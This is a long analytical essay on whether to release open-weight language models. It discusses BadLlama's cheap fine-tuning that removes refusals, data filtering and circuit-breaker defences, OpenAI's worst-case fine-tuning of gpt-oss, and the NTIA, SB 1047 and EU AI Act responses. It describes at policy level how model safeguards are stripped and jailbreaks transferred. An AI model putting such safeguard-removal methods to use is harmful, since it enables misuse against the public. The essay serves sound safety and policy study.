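Lermen and colleagues objected to filtering because much dangerous knowledge also has good uses. In *Deep Ignorance*, the keyword search flagged 9.36% of documents in the last phase of pre-training, but the second stage classified only 4.96% as being about the unwanted subject, so nearly half of the flagged documents were acceptable. A developer who relies on keywords alone loses all of those acceptable documents, and one who adds the second stage still removes papers that vaccine researchers might want the model to know. O'Brien and colleagues did not have to decide which knowledge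 to remove, because they took an existing benchmark as their target.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting its own model could train it on filtered data, then make up for some of the lost knowledge by giving trusted users access to a separate database on the sensitive subject. If the weights are released, anyone can supply such a database, so the model's ability to use one becomes a weakness.

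To measure that weakness, the team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could use facts from the abstract that they had not learned in pre-training. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering made the models much worse at using the supplied text, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the team tried.

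O'Brien and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a person could find the dangerous text with the same search tool, and the model adds little. That is reasonable for a fact that anyone can look up and apply, but less convincing for technical papers that a beginner can't follow. In that case the model helps by explaining and combining the papers, as Gopal and colleagues argued about their own experiment.

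Filtering also has to happen before pre-training, so it can't be added to Llama 2 or any other model already in circulation. A developer who later discovers a subject that the filter missed would have to pay for pre-training again to filter it out.

Filtering pre-training data seems to work only for precise knowledge. Two other groups filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and found that after safety training their models sometimes resisted jailbreaks less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues ran fine-tuning attacks on models from one of these groups and found no consistent benefit from the filtering. They suspect that a tendency, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, does not depend on any particular set of documents, whereas the details of a laboratory technique appear in only a few. If they are right, filtering can keep some virology knowledge out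 of a model but will do little to prevent deception or harassment.

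## From the experiments to decisions about releasing weights

The sixth premise of the BadLlama argument is that a developer can neither control nor recall weights once it has released them. Because the developer can't withdraw a model that proves dangerous in use, it has to judge the danger before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

### Whether anyone can take weights back

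The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, examined open-weight models for President Biden. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), it concluded that nobody can feasibly reverse a release. Developers can't see how people use the released model, but the agency also considered this privacy a benefit, because it lets a hospital or a bank use the model without sending confidential data to another company.

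A licence gives a developer some legal control. Llama 2's licence lets Meta end its agreement with anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the weights. Meta can enforce this against a company with a product and an address, but it can't check whether an anonymous user has deleted a file. NTIA also found that licence restrictions can be hard to enforce.

Hosting sites have more practical power, because they can remove altered models. GitHub told NTIA that most of what people post online stays obscure, so a model becomes widely available only when platforms help people find it. If that is right, a site that deletes unrestricted models or hides them from its search results keeps many casual users from finding them. It does little to stop people who already have a copy from sharing it in other ways. Mistral AI, for example, first published Mixtral, one of the models that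 the BadLlama group altered, over BitTorrent, which no single party controls.

Small adapters of the kind Volkov described make it even harder to take altered models out of circulation. If a hosting site deleted every altered copy of Llama 3 but kept Meta's original, anyone with the adapter could still turn that original into an unrestricted model.

Large models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, are somewhat easier to control because few people can run them at home. NTIA expected people who run large or heavily used models to rely on commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests are more likely to work. The authorities can find a firm that sells access to an altered version because it has to advertise, but a person who rents the same machines for a day is much harder to pick out from other customers. The protection from size is also temporary because smaller models are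 catching up. NTIA noted that the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 already outperformed the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

The remaining objection is that society can defend itself without controlling models. NTIA suggested better filters for fraudulent email, moderation of illegal content, and restrictions on the physical materials needed to make weapons. An appendix to its report illustrates how a government might choose among such measures by asking how much expertise a person needs before a model can help them make a weapon, and how easily that person can get the materials.

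In the agency's example, a government does nothing if the model helps only people with a specialist doctorate and the law already regulates the suppliers. If the model could help an average person, the options always include restricting its weights. This is the only option listed when the materials are already heavily regulated, presumably because regulation is already in use as a defence. The agency offered this as an illustration and did not propose actual thresholds, but even the illustration depends on knowing whom the model can help.

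The premise is therefore correct that a developer cannot recall released weights, but it overstates the loss of control. Hosting sites, data centres and filters can all reduce misuse of a released model, though none of them can restore the control the developer had before the release.

### The value of waiting

A developer that holds back its weights can publish them later, while a developer that publishes has no such choice left. This gives waiting some value, which a simple comparison can express. Waiting is the better choice if

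q × p × H > m × B

Here p is the probability that the release would cause serious harm, H is the size of that harm, and q is the probability that the delay reveals the danger in time. The delay lasts m months, and B is what the public loses for each month without the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of serious harm is 1%, the harm would be 1,000 times as large as one month's benefit, and the delay lasts six months. If the developer's tests would catch half of all dangerous models, waiting prevents 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 5 units of expected harm, where a unit equals one month's benefit, but gives up 6 units of benefit, so the developer should publish. If the tests would catch 80%, waiting prevents 8 units of expected harm, so the developer should wait.

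Irreversibility alone therefore does not justify holding weights back. A delay is useful only if someone learns something from it, and they would learn very little about misuse from testing a model with its refusals intact. H should also include only the harm that the release adds. If a rival publishes an equally capable model during those six months, much of the benefit of waiting disappears.

### The case for releasing in stages

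The BadLlama papers recommend that developers assess the risks of fine-tuning before deciding whether to release a model's weights, but they do not cover what to do if a model fails the assessment. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, many of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accepted that open-source software had done far more good than harm. But they argued that some highly capable models expected in the near future could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not publish the weights of those models, at least at first.

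They wanted developers to consider how people might fine-tune a model for misuse, and to look for other ways to provide the benefits of openness. One is staged release, in which a developer might give access first to its own testers, then to selected outside researchers, then to the public through a website, and publish the weights only if the earlier stages reveal no serious danger. According to NTIA, the pauses between stages give researchers time to study the model and let problems appear while few people have access. This can be slow, because research on a model's effects on society often takes months and sometimes years.

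A release stage that gives many people the weights is almost as irreversible as full publication, because the weights can leak. Meta offered the first LLaMA only to researchers, and it leaked. In his interview with Filan, Jeffrey Ladish called the leak predictable, since thousands of researchers had access, and thought Meta had probably known this.

Keeping the weights on the developer's servers avoids this problem, but it limits what outsiders can study. Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but Arditi and colleagues could not have found the refusal direction that way, because they had to read and change a model's internal activations. If staged release is to replace open weights in this kind of work, developers would have to give researchers much deeper access than ordinary customers get.

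Ladish also gave Filan a reason for caution that he thought was the most important part of the debate about marginal risk and had been left out of it. Open releases might bring forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Safeguards that keep such a system under human control might also make it slower or less capable, which would give a competitor that had copied or stolen the weights a reason to remove the safeguards. Ladish said he did not fully believe this story. The 2023 experiments support only its simplest assumption, that whoever holds the weights can undo what fine-tuning added.

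### The case for openness

Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, defended Meta's policy at the same Senate forum where Tristan Harris criticized Llama 2. He gave four reasons:

- American companies should set the technical standard that the world uses, because other countries were also building open models.
- Developers can make open models safer by choosing the training data, testing and fine-tuning the models, and working with cloud companies that add filters.
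- Open-source software is generally more secure, because more people can look for flaws and share the fixes.
- Open models give people and businesses access to tools that they could not build themselves.

The BadLlama results weaken Zuckerberg's second and third reasons. He said that the cloud filters would protect the systems that "most people will actually use", which is probably correct, but a person who wants harmful output will use something else. The comparison with software has a similar gap, because a security fix works when users choose to install it, and someone who has removed a model's refusals does not want them back. Outside scrutiny can still help a developer make its next model safer.

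Zuckerberg's first reason has become more complicated. Both of the leading open-weight models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested in July 2026 came from Chinese companies, so American releases evidently did not secure the lead he hoped for. But an American ban would not have stopped those models from appearing. NTIA made the same point in 2024, when it wrote that the risks would persist unless other countries able to build such models restricted them too.

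Six days after the forum, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee. In his opening statement, reproduced by Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript*, he compared open models to the shared technology behind the internet, on which many companies built their own products. He argued that a common open model would make AI progress faster, more reliable and more secure, and would help democracies stay ahead of their adversaries. The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, had just warned that published weights help foreign governments as much as they help start-ups and university researchers. Both claims can be true, and which effect is larger depends on how much each country could have built without the release.

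Openness also spreads power over the technology. If a handful of companies own every capable model, they decide who may use one, at what price and for what purpose. NTIA wrote in its request for public comment in the Federal Register (2024) that such concentration could hold back innovation by small businesses and universities. It added that open weights let smaller firms compete by adapting models that others have paid to train. In one of its examples, researchers had used LoRA to adapt a model to judge depth in images from surgical cameras. LoRA was also used to remove the refusals of the largest Llama 2, and a developer can't publish weights that allow one kind of fine-tuning but prevent the other.

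Open weights appeal to academic researchers mainly because they can examine a model directly. NTIA listed detecting weaknesses and studying how models work internally among the kinds of safety research that open weights allow. In research on refusals, for example, outsiders discovered the refusal direction, the sparse safety weights and the failures of published defences because they had access to the models' weights. If Meta had kept Llama 2 on its own servers, the public and other developers who rely on refusal training would know far less about how weak it is.

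People can also jailbreak closed models or fine-tune away their refusals. A thief could steal a company's weights, or a careless employee could leak them, and the public might never find out. NTIA acknowledged these weaknesses but pointed out that a company hosting its own model has defences, such as adding safety examples when customers fine-tune it, that do not work reliably once people have the weights. The agency also cited Seger and colleagues' finding that a jailbreak developed on Llama 2 worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Attackers can therefore use an open model to develop attacks on closed ones, though defenders can also use it to find the same weaknesses first.

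Many respondents to NTIA opposed restrictions. Databricks, which sells software for data and AI, argued that the benefits substantially outweigh the marginal risks even for the most advanced models. GitHub thought the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. Others argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. Companies that build on open models have a commercial interest in opposing restrictions, and those that sell access to closed models have an interest in supporting them.

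The two sides agree on more than the debate suggests. Zuckerberg told the senators that Meta did not publish everything and would reconsider its approach if AI came close to superintelligence. LeCun said that not every model can or should be open. Seger and colleagues wanted to restrict only some future models. The two sides disagree about how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep it closed, and about who has to produce the evidence.

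### What Meta did next

Meta kept publishing weights for some time after the BadLlama papers. Its Llama licences were never open-source in the usual sense. The Llama 2 licence forbade unlawful uses and required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. The permission requirement protected Meta from its largest competitors but had no effect on an individual who wanted to remove the model's refusals.

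In February 2025 Meta set out conditions for release in its Frontier AI Framework, which covers catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone cause such a catastrophe unless it could first reduce the risk to a moderate level. It also promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. These promises are closer to the concern raised in BadLlama than a promise about refusals would be, because they cover what a model enables someone to do. However, Meta itself judges whether a model meets the conditions.

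The company later moved away from publishing its best models. It kept Muse Spark closed, and in August 2026 it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. This mix fits what Zuckerberg told the senators in 2023, but it is not evidence that the BadLlama results changed his mind, because a company that spends billions of dollars on a model has strong commercial reasons to keep it private.

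### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI, which published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, provides the clearest example of a developer testing how others could misuse its weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company trained the model for harmful uses before deciding whether to release it. They objected that earlier reports on open models, including those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated harm from how often the released version refused, even though an attacker would alter that version.

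The gpt-oss study assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, more than 5,000 times BadLlama's. Such an attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss but could do a great deal of further training on it. The team first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering its score on a test of general scientific knowledge. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security, using reinforcement learning and giving it tools such as a web browser.

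OpenAI wanted to know whether the fine-tuned model would reach the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help that allows them to create known biological threats. OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had already judged to be below that level.

| What the test measured | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
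|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Above the expert baseline of about 20%; the released version scored 0% because it refused |
| Practical biological knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point above o3 |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Below o3 and below the expert baseline of 54% |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Slightly above the original model, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
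| Attacks on simulated computer networks | 0% without hints, the same as every other model tested |

The first row shows why BadLlama called for such tests. Testing only the released model would have given a score of zero, although the same weights could be made to score above human experts. Extra training in biology contributed to this gain, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals.

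Computer security was different because the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks. Removing refusals therefore revealed no new ability, and the extra training added little. The model usually failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would risk discovery when attacking a live system.

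OpenAI had also reduced the biology in the pre-training text by filtering out some hazardous material and including about half as much of several biology datasets. This had no clear effect, as the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training text had not been reduced in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues got much stronger results from filtering, but they removed nearly all the text on their chosen subject. A large model can apparently still learn a subject well from half as much text.

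OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these findings informed the company's decision to publish the weights. An internal safety group reviewed the findings and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests.

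Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they gave gpt-oss extra training but tested other open models as published, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. Correcting this would make the release of gpt-oss look safer. The study also had limits that may have understated the risk. The training data was small, the tools were simple, and a richer attacker could have continued pre-training on the missing biology text. Most of the biology questions were also harmless substitutes for the real tasks.

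OpenAI set the test, ran most of it and judged the outcome, and it had a commercial interest in releasing the model. However, it had SecureBio run additional biology tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. Concluding from these scores that the model is safe also depends on o3 being below the High level, which was OpenAI's own judgement. By then, OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

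A passing result also becomes less reliable over time. Attackers will have better training methods and tools in later years, and OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss, as it could a closed model, if an attacker succeeds. Wallace and colleagues also wanted developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases that each add little risk could still make the total risk from open models high.

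OpenAI's researchers found little earlier work on open-weight releases to guide them, and they hoped other developers would use their method. Few could repeat all of it, because it required OpenAI's own training system and a large budget. But removing refusals is cheap, so a smaller developer could at least do that first step and test the resulting model.

BadLlama had recommended something close to this two years earlier, but nothing in the paper by Wallace and colleagues connects the two. They credit the finding that fine-tuning removes safeguards to Yang and colleagues and several others, and they cite neither of the 2023 Palisade papers. Other groups had published similar results at about the same time as Palisade, so OpenAI did not need the Palisade papers in particular.

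### The American report on open weights

Biden asked for NTIA's report in an executive order of 30 October 2023. The order covered models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks, even if their developers had added safeguards. BadLlama relies on the same reasoning, but the paper came out a day after the order. The group had announced its findings on a forum earlier in October, and nothing in NTIA's account suggests that those posts influenced the order.

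NTIA received 332 public comments and published its conclusions in July 2024. Its report cited the BadLlama paper, including its cost figure of less than $200, as evidence that people with a model's weights can strip its safeguards. It cited Seger and colleagues for the same point. The report therefore documents US officials using the Palisade work, though only to support a statement of fact.

The agency then reached a conclusion that Lermen's forum post had argued against. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) called for monitoring open models but not for mandatory restrictions. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. The Open Technology Institute, a civil-society group that favours open models, welcomed this approach in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024).

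People can accept that refusals are cheap to remove without supporting limits on release. NTIA agreed with BadLlama about the technical facts and that released weights cannot be recalled. It disagreed about whether the abilities people could unlock were dangerous enough to justify limits, and in 2024 it thought that no existing model gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did.

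The agency also warned that evidence that a model is too dangerous to release may arrive only after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. It recommended that the government watch the best closed models, because open ones tend to match them later, and define which models should undergo testing before their weights become public. It called the delay between closed and open models the "policymaking runway" because that is the time a government has to act.

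The lag between closed and open models was already hard to measure in 2024. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told NTIA that open models were about a year and a half behind. Unlearn.AI, a company that uses AI in medical trials, estimated six months to a year. By mid-2026 the estimates had fallen to between four and seven months. These figures come from different tests, but if the recent ones are roughly right, a government that starts writing a law when a dangerous ability appears in a closed model will probably finish after open models have it too.

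President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and federal policy moved from monitoring open-weight models towards promoting them. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged such models and treated the decision to release one as the developer's.

### Who answers for a fine-tuned copy

Lawmakers who want to regulate altered models have to decide whether the original developer or the person who altered the model is responsible. California's legislature mostly chose the developer in SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power in training. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

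That duty extended to copies that other people had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. BadLlama cost less than $200. If someone had removed the refusals of a model covered by the bill for a similar amount, the law would have treated the result as a version of the original developer's model. The developer would also have had to consider such modifications when testing the model.

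The bill required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they still controlled. Its drafters had accepted that nobody can switch off weights already on other people's computers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people would use them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. Capable models are getting smaller, which supports his objection but doesn't settle who is responsible when someone alters a large one.

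The European Union's AI Act takes a lighter approach to most open models. It excuses their developers from some of the paperwork that it demands of others, but not if a model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb puts training at about 6 calculations per weight per token, which gives a rough figure for the largest Llama 2:

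6 × 70 billion weights × 2 trillion tokens = 8.4 × 10²³

This is about a twelfth of the threshold, so a model like Llama 2 would normally keep the exemption. Developers of models above the threshold have to assess and reduce systemic risks and carry out adversarial testing, whether or not they publish the weights.

Someone who modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this usually happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Removing the refusals of the largest Llama 2 cost about one 13,000th as much as pre-training it. If cost is a fair guide to computing, that is less than one 4,000th of the threshold. Anyone who does this may still break other laws by using the altered model for fraud or violence, but the Act's rules for model developers would almost never apply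 to them.
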